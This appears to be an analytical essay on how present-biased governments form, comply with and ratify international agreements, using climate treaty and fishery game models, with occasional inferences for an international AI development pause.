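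For an AI pause, this suggests that present bias would attract more members if governments expected the pause mainly to prevent harm that developers cause in their own countries, but not if they expected AI developed anywhere to endanger every country equally. This inference comes from a pollution model with identical states and leaves out any advantage that a non-member might gain over the members by continuing to develop AI.

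Other reasons for wanting to commit can enlarge a treaty even when the harm is fully shared. One is the need to reassure organized industries, which in Harstad's model invest in cheaper ways to cut emissions only if the government commits to a standard in advance, as a treaty allows it to do. If V is the resulting net gain to the country, measured in the units of the standard game, the condition for joining becomes

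(m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 2V

The left side is the same as in the condition with present bias and a spillover ratio of 1, but V can exceed 0.5, so more states can join. If V is 4, for example, five states join. The limit is therefore three when harm is fully shared because present bias can add so little to the value of joining, and a larger domestic benefit would raise that limit.

### Shallow duties

A treaty can also grow because it asks for less. The standard game assumes that members count one another's harm in full. Harstad considers what happens if they count it at only a fraction w of its value. He argues that this can result when countries propose their own contributions, as they do under the Paris Agreement. With no present bias, a state then joins if

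m ≤ 1 + 2/w

With w = 1, this gives three members, and with w = 0.1 it gives 21. Each of the 21 members adds a tenth of a unit of restraint for each of the 20 others, which comes to two units, the same as each member of the deep treaty of three adds. The shallow treaty therefore produces seven times as much extra restraint in total. Harstad uses this result, which he credits to Finus and Maus, to explain why the Paris Agreement attracted more countries than the Kyoto Protocol.

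Combining shallow duties with present bias gives the condition

m ≤ 1 + (1 + √(1 + ((1 − β)/s)²))/w

With w = 0.1, β = 0.7 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the limit rises from 21 to 42 members. If the harm is fully shared, the limit stays at 21. So shallow duties can explain a large treaty on a global problem, but present bias explains much less.

### Treaties signed to win elections

Governments may also sign treaties to influence the next election. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, argue that incumbents seeking re-election tend to negotiate weak treaties, which a later government may or may not keep.

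Suppose a green party finds emission cuts less costly than a brown party does, and the median voter's view lies between theirs. If the penalty for breaking the treaty is severe, both parties will comply, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either. If the penalty is milder, only the green party will comply, so a median voter who wants compliance has a reason to vote green. Incumbents from either party can therefore have an electoral reason to sign a treaty. A green incumbent benefits from one weak enough that the brown party would break it. A brown incumbent can benefit from an even weaker one, which only the green party would keep and which the median voter would rather break.

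The electoral motive could help explain large memberships even when harm is fully shared, because it does not require the treaty to protect mainly the country that signs it. But it implies a different kind of treaty, one whose outcome depends on which party wins the election. A present-biased government that foresees its successors' behaviour wants the treaty to bind all of them, whichever party wins.

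Harstad and Kessler think their theory can better explain why democracies sign more environmental treaties than other states do. Frequent changes of government lower β in their model, so democracies have more to gain from binding their successors. But the electoral explanation also predicts that democracies will sign more, because only governments that face competitive elections can use treaties to win them. The difference is therefore weak evidence for either explanation over the other. Evidence on penalties would be more useful, because incumbents should seek penalties severe enough to deter all parties if they want to bind their successors, but avoid such penalties if they want to distinguish themselves from their opponents.

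### States that expect others to leave

The remaining explanation makes a different assumption about how states decide whether to leave. In the standard game, a member considering withdrawal assumes that all the others will stay. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, call this assumption unrealistic. A farsighted government also considers whether its departure would lead others to leave, and which members would remain once the departures stopped.

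In the standard game, membership in a treaty of five is worth 8 to each state, compared with business as usual. A state that left alone would get 12, because the four remaining members would each add three units of restraint, so on the standard test it leaves. But a treaty of four is unstable, so another member would leave too, and the first state would get only 6 outside a treaty of three. If it foresees this, it stays. By the same reasoning, a treaty of six is unstable, because one state could leave and free-ride on the other five, which would stay.

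Harstad reports the sequence of farsightedly stable treaty sizes that Ray and Vohra found for the linear-quadratic case: 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and so on. The larger sizes depend on the assumption that departing states can form smaller treaties of their own. Vosooghi and colleagues extend the approach to a model of the world economy and climate in which countries can differ in capital, productivity and fossil fuel reserves. They also find that large coalitions can survive and that several can coexist. The governments in their model discount exponentially, so these coalitions do not result from present bias.

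*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a review of this literature, rightly notes that the prediction of a small coalition depends heavily on what states expect to happen when one of them leaves. But it goes somewhat too far in concluding that coalitions are typically small entirely because of the internal and external stability tests, since Harstad and Kessler keep both tests and still obtain larger treaties when spillovers are low.

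A farsighted government stays in a treaty because it fears that its departure would set off others. In Harstad and Kessler's model, a present-biased government can value membership even if the others would carry on without it, because it wants to restrain its successors. The aftermath of a withdrawal could therefore help distinguish the two motives. Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 did not set off a chain of departures, which fits the farsighted explanation poorly. This is weak evidence, though, because the first round of Kyoto commitments was due to end the following year, so the other members had little left to escape by leaving.

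## Can present bias help when the harm is fully shared?

Present bias can help sustain a large coalition even when the harm is fully shared, but only under demanding assumptions. *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) models countries that fish one common stock, so each country's catch leaves fewer fish for all of them equally. In this model, a strong enough bias can hold together a coalition of every country, whereas Harstad and Kessler's deep treaty stops at three members when harm is fully shared. The bias makes competition between the countries more destructive, which makes leaving the coalition less attractive.

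### The fishing model

Economists call this setting the great fish war, after a model that Levhari and Mirman published in 1980. In each period, M countries take their catches from a stock x, and the fish left in the sea then grow:

x next period = (x now − total catch)^α

The units are chosen so that an unfished stock settles at 1. The closer α is to 1, the more slowly the stock recovers. A country's utility is the natural logarithm of its catch, so a catch that is 10 percent larger adds the same utility whether the catch is large or small. Each government discounts later utility by β·δ^t. Its choice of catch then comes down to maximizing

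ln(own catch) + βκ·ln(fish left in the sea), where κ = αδ/(1 − αδ)

Alderborn and Marín-Solano use the term "bionomic multiplier" for κ, the weight that an unbiased government puts on the remaining fish. If α and δ are both 0.95, κ is 9.26, but a government with β = 0.7 uses a weight of only 6.48 and so leaves fewer fish.

Suppose that m countries form a coalition that maximizes its members' average payoff, while every other country fishes for itself. All of them choose their catches at the same time. Each outsider then takes this share of the stock:

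1/(M − m + 1 + βκ)

The coalition takes the same share as one outsider, and its members divide it equally. If three countries with β = 0.7 all cooperate, together they take 13.4 percent of the stock each period. If one leaves, it takes 11.8 percent and the other two take 11.8 percent between them, so the total rises to 23.6 percent.

### When a member stays

A member that leaves no longer has to divide a share with its partners, so its catch rises at first. But the total catch also rises, and the stock shrinks. Alderborn and Marín-Solano compare the payoff from staying with the payoff from leaving for good. Their test can be rearranged to show that a member stays if

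ln m ≤ (1 + βκ/w) · ln(1 + 1/(M − m + 1 + βκ)), where w = 1 − δ + βδ

The left side is the gain from no longer dividing the share, and the right side is the loss from heavier competition. The current stock does not affect the comparison, so a coalition that is stable at the start stays stable.

Without present bias, β and w both equal 1, and the right side is always below 1. Since ln 3 is about 1.10, a coalition of three or more cannot last. Kwon (2006) had already found this limit of two members in *Partial International Coordination in the Great Fish War*.

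With present bias, the right side can exceed 1. For α = δ = 0.95, Alderborn and Marín-Solano find that the coalition of all countries is stable in these ranges:

| Number of countries | Values of β |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0036 to 0.8388 |
| 4 | 0.0066 to 0.6167 |
| 5 | 0.0093 to 0.4980 |
| 20 | 0.0502 to 0.1242 |

At β = 0.7, full cooperation is therefore possible among three countries but not four. Full cooperation among 20 would require a β of about 0.12 or less, far below the usual estimates for individuals. With these values of α and δ, the formula implies that full cooperation among more than 22 countries is impossible at any β.

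### Why a low β helps and a low δ hurts

The figures below illustrate the effect of β by comparing the catch of a country that leaves a coalition of three with what it would have caught as a member. They follow from the model's equations with α = δ = 0.95.

| β | Catch in the first period | When it falls below a member's catch | Catch in the long run | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 17 periods later | 47% | Leave |
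| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 11 periods later | 24% | Stay |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 7 periods later | 11% | Stay |

Present bias hardly changes the initial gain from leaving. But biased governments deplete the stock faster once they compete, so the losses from leaving come sooner and grow larger. Present bias also makes a government care less about those losses, which makes leaving more attractive, but this effect is usually weak because β gives extra weight to only one period. The first catch outweighs everything else only when β is close to zero, which is why each range in the earlier table has a lower end.

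Plain impatience works differently. A government with no present bias and a δ of 0.912 has the same βκ as the government with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, so it takes the same catches inside and outside the coalition. If it left, its catch would follow the path in the second row of the table. It would choose to leave because it discounts each later period by almost 9 percent relative to the one before, so the poor catches from the eleventh period onward count for much less against the good ones before them. The present-biased government discounts those poor catches by only 5 percent a period.

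A low β therefore helps because it has its full effect when a government weighs today's catch against the future, but little effect when the government chooses between two long series of catches, one as a member and one as an outsider.

### Why the treaty model gives a different answer

Present-biased governments value Harstad and Kessler's treaty because it binds their successors, but when harm is fully shared, this gain is too small to bring in a fourth member. The fishing coalition doesn't bind successors, because it decides anew each period, and its members' present bias affects every decision. A country with a fish stock to itself would therefore gain nothing from such a coalition.

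The models also differ in how states behave without an agreement. In Harstad and Kessler's model, β does not affect business as usual, so present bias does not make free-riding more harmful. In the fishing model, stronger present bias (a lower β) raises the catch of every state outside the agreement. The fishing model is therefore the better guide where present bias distorts what governments do now as well as what they want from their successors. Hepburn and colleagues, cited by Alderborn and Marín-Solano, suggest that hyperbolic discounting by regulators partly explains the collapse of the Canadian cod and Peruvian anchovy fisheries.

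A moderate present bias can leave more fish in the sea than no bias. When three countries are unbiased, only two cooperate, and the total catch is 17.8 percent of the stock. If all three have β = 0.7, they all cooperate and catch 13.4 percent. If β is below 0.5, they still all cooperate but catch more than 17.8 percent.

### Several stable outcomes at once

Alderborn and Marín-Solano also work through an example with eight countries, α = 0.96 and δ = 0.97:

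| Members | Values of β at which the coalition is stable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0138 to 0.0272, and 0.4676 to 0.9952 |
| 3 | 0.0272 to 0.0332, and 0.3269 to 0.4676 |
| 4 | 0.2936 to 0.3269 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | none |
| 8 | 0.0056 to 0.3844 |

At β = 0.7, only a coalition of two is stable. At β = 0.35, coalitions of three and eight are both stable, and at about 0.3269 a coalition of four is too. A coalition of eight is stable at β = 0.35 when a coalition of four is not, because the eighth member reduces the total catch more than the fourth. The fourth would reduce it from 56 to 51 percent of the stock, and the eighth reduces it from 30 to 17 percent. A coalition that grew one member at a time would stop at three, but one that began with all eight countries would stay together.

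Larger coalitions are easier to sustain if the coalition can set its catch before the outsiders choose theirs. With δ = 0.99 and β = 0.5, a coalition of all seven countries is then stable at every value of α the model allows. With β = 0.66, it is stable only if the stock recovers quickly (α is at most 0.41).

### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that a country that leaves stays out. Suppose instead that a government could leave for one period and its successor could rejoin at once. The model's equations imply that it would then stay only if

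ln m ≤ (1 + βκ) · ln(1 + 1/(M − m + 1 + βκ))

The right side is below 1 for every value of β, so the limit returns to two. Present bias supports a larger coalition only if a country that leaves stops cooperating for a long time. This suggests that present bias would not support an AI pause that a country could leave for a few months and then rejoin.

Large coalitions in this model also need governments that foresee their own and one another's future bias. Alderborn and Marín-Solano note that sophisticated and naive governments behave alike in the model. With logarithmic utility, the value of leaving 1 percent more fish does not depend on how heavily later governments will fish, so both kinds of government choose the same catch today. But they may differ on whether to stay in a coalition. A naive government that expects every government, including its own, to lose its bias from the next period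 on will underestimate the overfishing that would follow its departure, and the equations imply that it would leave any coalition of three or more.

Logarithmic utility is also restrictive because it makes a catch of zero infinitely bad and fixes how willing countries are to move consumption between periods. Alderborn's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Agents*, considers other utility functions and countries with unequal present bias. But it compares full cooperation only with no cooperation, so it does not test whether a single member would leave.

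The model also assumes that the countries are identical and that only one coalition can form. Unequal patience does not by itself produce larger coalitions. *A Great Fish War Model with Asymmetric Players* (2010) gives countries different discount rates without present bias, and Alderborn and Marín-Solano report that coalitions are still limited to two countries. Differences in cost may help more. In the fishery model of *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, coalitions are more likely to succeed when fishing costs differ more among states.

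Unequal patience can also break up a coalition. Bataille and Zou (2024), in *International Fisheries Agreements*, model two countries that discount exponentially at different rates and can leave at any time. Under any fixed division of the joint payoff, one of them eventually leaves. The more patient country has reason to stay while the stock recovers and to leave once it has recovered enough. Their example is Norway, which left an arrangement for sharing Atlantic herring in 2002, after the stock had recovered and its migration had changed. They find that a division that changes over time can keep both countries in. The result shows how much the fishing model relies on assuming identical countries and permanent membership. It does not show what unequal values of β would do, because Bataille and Zou's countries have no present bias.

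### A climate game with present-biased countries

*Present biased compared to time consistent preferences* (Wolff, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, examines present bias in a climate game where harm is fully shared. Countries use energy in three periods and can invest in cleaner technology in the first two. Without an agreement, present-biased countries invest less and emit more than unbiased ones. This agrees with the fishing model, in which present bias makes competition more harmful.

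Wolff also concludes that present bias can reduce emissions under a self-enforcing agreement if the members are patient and sophisticated. The argument is weak because it relies on a calculation that, when countries are present-biased, emissions fall more steeply as the discount factor rises, which does not mean that emissions are lower. Because present bias reduces the discount factor, the same calculation implies higher emissions.

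Wolff adds that sophisticated members would invest at the first opportunity because they want to avoid procrastinating. But the second opportunity is the last, and a member that misses both is no longer cooperating. A government that is sure its successor will invest at that point has a reason to leave the cost to that successor, unless waiting would lose too much of the benefit. Wolff does not calculate how many countries would join. The thesis therefore supports the claim that present bias makes conduct worse without an agreement, but not the claim that this would sustain a large agreement.

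## Will governments comply when the due date arrives?

A present-biased government will often want to break its promise on the due date, even if it sincerely wanted the obligation when it signed. Present bias makes a breach more attractive and a future penalty less of a deterrent. But present bias can help compliance in one situation, when a breach would also free the government's successors from a lasting treaty.

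### Two governments on the due date

Suppose two governments agree that each will carry out a measure in the next period. The measure costs each of them 10, and each side's restraint gives both sides 7 one period later. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the agreement is worth 2.19 to each government when it signs. On the due date, the possible outcomes are worth the following to each government:

| Outcome | No bias (β = 1) | Present-biased (β = 0.7) |
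|---|---|---|
| Both comply | +3.30 | −0.69 |
| It complies and its partner does not | −3.35 | −5.35 |
| It breaks the deal and its partner complies | +6.65 | +4.66 |
| Both break the deal | 0 | 0 |

A government that breaks the agreement saves 10 and loses only the benefit of 7 that its own compliance would have brought it. Whatever its partner does, an unbiased government gains 3.35 by breaking the agreement, and a present-biased one gains 5.35. The two unbiased governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by breaking the agreement but both would rather they both comply than both break it. The two present-biased governments no longer want joint compliance, because each would be 0.69 better off if both broke the agreement.

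A penalty that arrives one period after a breach must be 3.53 to deter the unbiased government (3.35 divided by 0.95) and 8.04 to deter the present-biased one (5.35 divided by 0.665). The penalty must be 2.3 times as large for the present-biased government because its temptation to breach is 60 percent greater and it gives the later penalty 30 percent less weight.

Penalties work much better when they are prompt. To deter the present-biased government, a penalty in the same period as the breach would need to be worth only 5.35 to it. A delay of one period raises that figure by half, while each further period adds only about 5 percent. If the "present" is a term in office, this suggests that verification of an AI pause would deter breaches best if it exposed them while the government responsible was still in power.

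Preparation also reduces the gain from a breach. If it lowers the cost of the measure from 10 to 8, the present-biased government gains about 3.35 by breaching, the same as an unbiased government facing the full cost. But Battaglini and Harstad find that incumbents facing re-election are tempted to rely too much on technology, and too little on sanctions, to make compliance credible.

### When a breach also frees later governments

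The example covers a single period, so a breach doesn't affect what later governments do. Harstad and Kessler study a deep treaty whose duties last forever, and ask when it is self-enforcing, meaning that members keep it because breaking it would leave them worse off. In their model, a government that breaks the treaty returns to business as usual, and so do all its successors. With probability q, the other members respond one period later by returning to business as usual for good; otherwise, they carry on as before.

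The condition for compliance is easiest to derive if restraint is measured in multiples of business as usual, and each unit prevents harm worth 1 at home. Exercising a units then costs a²/2. With m members and a spillover ratio of s, a deep treaty requires each member to exercise

a = (1 + (m − 1)s)/β

A breach changes the government's payoff in three ways:

- In the current period, it saves (a² − 1)/2 and suffers a − 1 in extra harm at home, for a net gain of (a − 1)²/2.
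- In each later period, its successors save (a² − 1)/2, which it multiplies by β, and the country suffers a − 1 in extra harm, which it counts in full.
- In each later period, if the partners have retaliated, it also loses (m − 1)s(a − 1).

The discount factors for the later periods add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 if δ = 0.9. Adding the three effects and rearranging gives Harstad and Kessler's Proposition 2 in this form:

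(m − 1)s · [1 − δ(1 − β) − 2qδβ] ≤ (1 − β) · [δ(1 + β) − 1]

The right side is negative unless β is at least 1/δ − 1, and Harstad and Kessler show that no deep treaty is self-enforcing below that level. At that level, a government gives all future periods together the same weight as the present one. A government with a lower β cares more about the present period, so even certain and permanent retaliation cannot deter it. The threshold is 0.11 if δ is 0.9, and 0.23 if a period is a four-year term and δ is 0.81.

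A moderate bias can help above the threshold. The table below shows the limits for q = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a spillover ratio of 0.1. Its last column comes from the corrected participation formula.

| β | Largest coalition that would comply | Largest coalition that would form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 10 |

Unbiased governments would form a treaty of three states and then break it. With β between 0.3 and 0.9, every coalition that would form would also comply. With β at 0.2, ten states would be willing to join if they could count on compliance, but governments would break a treaty with more than seven members.

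### Why a moderate bias can help

The table applies the same δ and spillover ratio to a treaty with five members. Its last column gives the lowest chance of retaliation that would deter a breach.

| β | Duty, in multiples of business as usual | Gain this period | Gain from freeing successors | Loss if partners retaliate | Chance of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 55.6% |
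| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 3.60 | 26.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.62 | −0.81 | 6.48 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 6.72 | −4.95 | 13.20 | 13.4% |

Present bias increases the immediate gain from a breach here too, from 0.08 to 0.50 at β = 0.7. But present-biased governments also negotiate stricter duties, so each would lose more restraint by its partners if it breached. A breach would also free a government's successors to exploit the other members forever. An unbiased government would benefit from this, but a present-biased one benefits less, or even loses, because it wants its successors to exercise restraint. At β = 0.5, the government's loss from no longer being able to bind them is half as large as its gain in the current period.

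In the two-government example, a government that fails to comply loses nothing comparable, because the measure ends after one period and its terms do not become stricter as β falls. Present bias therefore makes governments less willing to comply with a one-off sacrifice, but it can make them more willing to comply with a lasting treaty that they also value because it constrains their successors.

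This advantage shrinks as spillovers grow. The condition implies that a bias of strength β lowers the required chance of retaliation, compared with no bias, only if

(m − 1)s < [δ(1 + β) − 1]/(1 − δ)

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 5.3. For a treaty among ten states on a fully shared harm, the left side is 9. Because 9 is greater than 5.3, present bias makes that treaty slightly harder to enforce, raising the required chance from 55.6 to 56.5 percent.

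### If a state can break the treaty once and then resume

The advantage also depends on what follows an unpunished breach. In Harstad and Kessler's model, partners who overlook one breach never react to later ones, so the successors have no reason to comply either. Real partners might overlook one breach and punish the next. Suppose that every breach carries a fresh risk q that the treaty collapses. A successor then has as much reason to comply as any earlier government, so a breach that goes unpunished frees only the government that commits it. The model's payoffs now imply that a government complies if

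q ≥ (1/δ − 1)/β

Harstad derives this condition for governments without present bias, for whom the right side is 1/δ − 1. With δ = 0.9, the required chance of retaliation is 11 percent for an unbiased government, 16 percent at β = 0.7, 22 percent at 0.5 and 37 percent at 0.3. Under this condition, present bias always makes compliance harder, whatever the number of members or the spillover ratio. It makes compliance easier only where governments expect a single breach to end their country's compliance for good.

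Less demanding duties are easier to enforce. If the treaty requires only half as much restraint beyond business as usual, the chance of retaliation needed to secure compliance falls by two thirds, to about 5 percent at β = 0.7. The cost of the extra restraint rises with its square, so halving the restraint removes three quarters of the temptation to defect but much less of the benefit. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Harstad makes a similar point about the Paris Agreement, arguing that its voluntary pledges make it more likely to be self-enforcing.

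### Short and long punishments

How long retaliation lasts matters more when governments are present-biased. Suppose the two governments in the opening example face the same choice in every period, and a breach suspends cooperation for a fixed time. Each lost period of cooperation is worth 3.30, before discounting to the date of the breach. To deter a breach with δ = 0.95, the suspension must last at least:

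| β | Length of suspension |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 periods |
| 0.7 | 3 periods |
| 0.5 | 5 periods |
| 0.3 | 11 periods |
| 0.2 | 23 periods |
| below 0.144 | no length is enough |

At β = 0.7, present bias takes 30 percent off the weight a government gives any future loss, whether brief or permanent. Even so, the government would lose 43.9 from a permanent end to cooperation, eight times what it gains from a breach, so it still complies. A brief loss may no longer be enough to deter a breach.

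*Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for well-known strategies in that game. It finds that present bias makes cooperation harder to sustain with forgiving strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move, but has little effect under the grim trigger, in which one breach ends cooperation forever.

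Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, give a general measure of the effect. They define an effective discount factor,

βδ/(1 − δ + βδ)

which is the constant factor at which an unbiased player would put the same value on an endless stream of equal payoffs. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, it is 0.93. A present-biased government therefore reacts to a permanent penalty almost as a patient one would, although it gives a penalty that lasts only for the next period a weight of 0.665.

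In the prisoner's dilemma, Chade and colleagues find that lowering either β or δ can only shrink the set of outcomes that players can sustain. In some other games, a stronger bias can enlarge the set. This happens because a player who breaks a deal can count on some minimum payoff afterwards, and a more biased player values that future minimum less, so the other players can hold it to a lower payoff. If both β and δ are close enough to 1, players can sustain cooperation as widely as in the standard theory.

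Chade and colleagues also show that threats can sustain any of these outcomes while leaving each player content with its own future compliance. If a threat is severe enough to make today's government comply, that government also wants its successors to comply, because it gives less weight than they will to the gains from a breach relative to the later punishment. Foreign threats can thus remove the conflict between a government and its successors that arises when it plans alone.

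Evidence on people supports the idea that patience promotes cooperation. In *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, Kim (2023) had laboratory subjects make all their decisions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma at once, but paid them over a long period. Subjects paid weekly cooperated more than those paid monthly, as the theory predicts when the next round's payoff comes sooner.

### Punishments that governments must carry out themselves

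A threat works only if governments would carry it out. Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, study the harshest punishments that players would accept. Without present bias, the harshest is usually a "stick and carrot" punishment, in which everyone suffers severely for a short time and then returns to full cooperation. Players endure it because refusing would restart the punishment and postpone the return to cooperation.

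Present bias weakens this arrangement. Players bear the stick immediately, while β reduces the value they place on the later carrot that is meant to make them accept it. Obara and Park find that, among punishments that ease over time, the harshest one has a narrower gap between stick and carrot when players are present-biased, and may never return to full cooperation. If punishments need not ease over time, the harshest one may alternate indefinitely between harsher and milder phases. Even very patient players, with δ close to 1, cannot push a present-biased player down to the lowest payoff that the others could force on it in a single round.

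Obara and Park find that the best form of cooperation is constant over time, since players who can sustain a level of cooperation in one period can sustain it in all of them. But in their game, players benefit from joint restraint immediately. The game therefore leaves out the delay between cost and benefit that makes a present-biased government want to start later.

Punishments can also start by mistake when governments cannot observe each other clearly. Ye, Cheng and McDonald (2017), in *Cartel Trigger Price Strategies and Time Inconsistency*, model firms that restrict output but see only a market price that also moves at random. If the price falls below a set level, the firms compete for several periods before they cooperate again. As β falls, the best arrangement restricts output less and has longer price wars, though the chance of a price war stays the same. Below a critical β, the cartel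 collapses. If the same holds for an AI pause, poor verification would harm present-biased governments more, because each mistaken accusation would suspend the pause for longer.

### Who can forgive a breach

Long punishments also hurt the countries that impose them, so everyone may prefer to cancel them. *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* (Asheim, 1997) uses one theory to cover both this problem and that of a person who abandons their own plan. In this theory, a person's plan is credible only if their later selves would not replace it with a better one, and a threat only if the parties would not jointly agree to drop it.

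Harstad and Kessler favor treaties over domestic promises because a successor government can excuse itself from a domestic promise but needs its partners' consent to be excused from a treaty obligation. They add that a threatened punishment can survive renegotiation if it hurts the defector more than the other members, or if the defector has no bargaining power in the renegotiation.

The opening example shows a gap in this argument. Suppose cooperation has been suspended after a breach. Two unbiased governments would each gain 3.30 by resuming at once, so they have a strong reason to cut the suspension short. Two governments with β = 0.7 would each lose 0.69 by resuming at once and would rather resume in the next period. Their threat to suspend cooperation is therefore more credible, but so is the risk that they won't cooperate in the first place. If both have obligations due on the same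 date, each would gain 0.69 by agreeing to excuse each other, so neither has a reason to insist that the other comply.

A joint waiver is a particular danger for one-off measures. If the measure recurs, one waiver may lead to another, and a sophisticated government will refuse if it sees more than a 1.6 percent chance that the waiver would end cooperation altogether. A naive government sees no such risk because it expects to comply next time. Staggered due dates could also help prevent waivers, because a government that has no obligation due this period would lose 4.66 by excusing its partner and so has good reason to object.

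Mason, Polasky and Tarui (2016), in *Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation*, propose a punishment that unbiased countries would not want to renegotiate. A country that emits too much must then emit very little for one or more periods while the others emit more, after which all of them return to the efficient path. Mason and colleagues note that real sanctions are also mostly temporary. They analyse the one-period version and prove that if the offender would accept its punishment, the other countries also have a reason to carry out their part.

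Present-biased offenders are less likely to accept penance. In the recurring version of the two-government example, suppose that an offender must carry out the measure alone for one period before cooperation resumes. An unbiased government values the loss from this penance at 6.32 and the gain from a breach at 3.35, so it complies. A government with β = 0.7 values the loss at only 4.42 and the gain at 5.35, so it breaks the deal. It would then put off the penance, because performing it now instead of next period would leave it 0.92 worse off, even after counting the earlier return to cooperation. An unbiased offender would be 2.97 better off performing it now.

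### Do fixed-mandate treaties enforce themselves?

Harstad and Kessler maintain that a fixed-mandate treaty is self-enforcing if the extra restraint it requires is no more than α* = 2(1 − β)/β. They argue that a government willing to sign such a treaty would make itself worse off by leaving, whatever the other members do. But the calculation behind α* covers only later periods, because a government that signs doesn't have to exercise the extra restraint until the next period. A government in office on the due date has to exercise it immediately, so it has an additional reason to leave.

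If withdrawal takes effect at once and ends the duty for good, a government stays only if the value of binding its successors exceeds its own cost today. The model's payoffs then limit the extra restraint to

2δ(1 − β)/(1 − δ(1 − β))

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 74 percent above business as usual, compared with 86 percent under α*. Requiring one period's notice before withdrawal restores the 86 percent limit. A government that gives notice must still meet its own obligation, so it would free only its successors, which it does not want to do.

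Other exit rules can make a larger difference. The table shows the largest mandate that would last when δ = 0.9, measured as extra restraint above business as usual.

| What follows if a government stops complying | β = 0.9 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves after one period's notice | 22% | 86% | 200% |
| It leaves at once and its country never returns | 20% | 74% | 164% |
| It leaves at once, and its successor signs again next period | 10% | 33% | 62% |
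| It breaks the duty, and its successors comply anyway | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the next government is likely to rejoin the treaty, today's government can leave briefly with little harm to its long-term plans. Easy re-entry therefore cuts the sustainable mandate by more than half in this case, though it may be attractive for other reasons.

The last row concerns a government that breaches its obligation without withdrawing. If it expects its successors to comply regardless, it gains from breaching any mandate above zero, and a notice period does not prevent this. Harstad and Kessler's claim therefore holds only if a breach makes later governments less likely to comply. At β = 0.7, the sustainable mandate is 65 percent if there is an even chance that one breach permanently ends the country's compliance, and 33 percent if the chance is one in ten.

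The other members are unlikely to supply the missing threat. Under a fixed-mandate treaty, one member's exit gives the rest no reason to leave. This keeps the treaty from unravelling, but it also means that a defector need not fear retaliation. Druzin (2017) argues instead, in *The Coming Collapse of the Paris Agreement*, that the value of environmental treaties depends directly on the number of members, and that Paris would probably unravel after an American exit. His argument fits a deep treaty better, because each member's restraint there depends on that of the others.

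A notice period also has to last longer than the period the government treats as the present. If present bias comes from rotation in office and a term lasts four years, a government that gives one year's notice early in its term could still spend three years free of the obligation. By inference from these models, an AI pause with a fixed limit would be more secure if withdrawal took effect only after the next election, and if the parties treated resuming development during the notice period as a breach.

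### Leaving room for new information

A government may also have a good reason to miss its target if a measure turns out to cost more than anyone expected. Other states may find it hard to tell this from a preference reversal, and strict enforcement punishes both.

Arvaniti and Jaakkola (2025), in *Environmental policy in the presence of bias and uncertainty*, examine this problem in a model of the European Union's emissions trading scheme. They assume that no government would leave the Union over climate policy, because leaving would do it far too much harm. After the rules are set, each government privately learns how much weight it puts on energy use relative to environmental damage. By then it also undervalues the damage by a factor β, so it invests less in clean energy than it would earlier have thought right.

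When each government chooses a rule for itself in advance, the best one is a minimum level of investment. Governments under little pressure may invest more than the minimum, while those under heavy pressure must at least meet it. The minimum is the investment that a government at a certain cutoff weight would choose for itself, and the cutoff satisfies

(average weight among governments above the cutoff)/(cutoff weight) = 1/β

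If the weights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the minimum constrains no governments when β = 1, 27 percent when β = 0.9, and 69 percent when β = 0.7, starting with those under the most pressure. At β = 0.5 or below, it constrains every government, so the best rule is a single level of investment with no discretion. The more present-biased governments are, the less a treaty should allow them to claim special circumstances on the due date, even though some claims will be justified.

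## How does ratification change what present-biased states can agree?

A treaty usually needs approval at signature and again at ratification, often from different bodies and with an election in between. If the duty begins on ratification, a present-biased ratifier may reject what an equally present-biased signatory approved when the duty was still in the future. Negotiators can prevent this by starting the duty only after the last body able to block it has acted. The problem does not arise in Harstad and Kessler's model, where a government joins simply by signing.

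### The same treaty on three dates

The measure again costs 10 and yields 14 one period later, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. A government signs the treaty at date 0, the legislature votes on it at date 1, and the duty begins at date 1 or date 2. All the decision-makers have the same preferences and differ only in when they decide.

| Who decides | Duty begins on ratification (date 1) | Duty begins one period later (date 2) |
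|---|---|---|
| Signatory, date 0 | +2.19 | +2.08 |
| Ratifier, date 1 | −0.69 | +2.19 |
| Government in office, date 2 | no treaty | −0.69 |

If the duty begins on ratification, the legislature faces the cost immediately and refuses to ratify. If it begins one period later, the signatory and the legislature both approve, and the cost falls on whoever governs at date 2, when the treaty already binds the state. The delay lowers the signatory's payoff only from 2.19 to 2.08, so a sophisticated signatory, which foresees the legislature's refusal, will propose the later date. A naive signatory will propose the earlier date because it prefers the higher payoff and expects the legislature to agree.

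Each further approval that takes a period likewise reduces the treaty's value to the signatory by 5 percent. If waiting also reduces the benefit by 6 percent a period, the duty has to begin within four periods, which leaves time for at most three approvals after signature.

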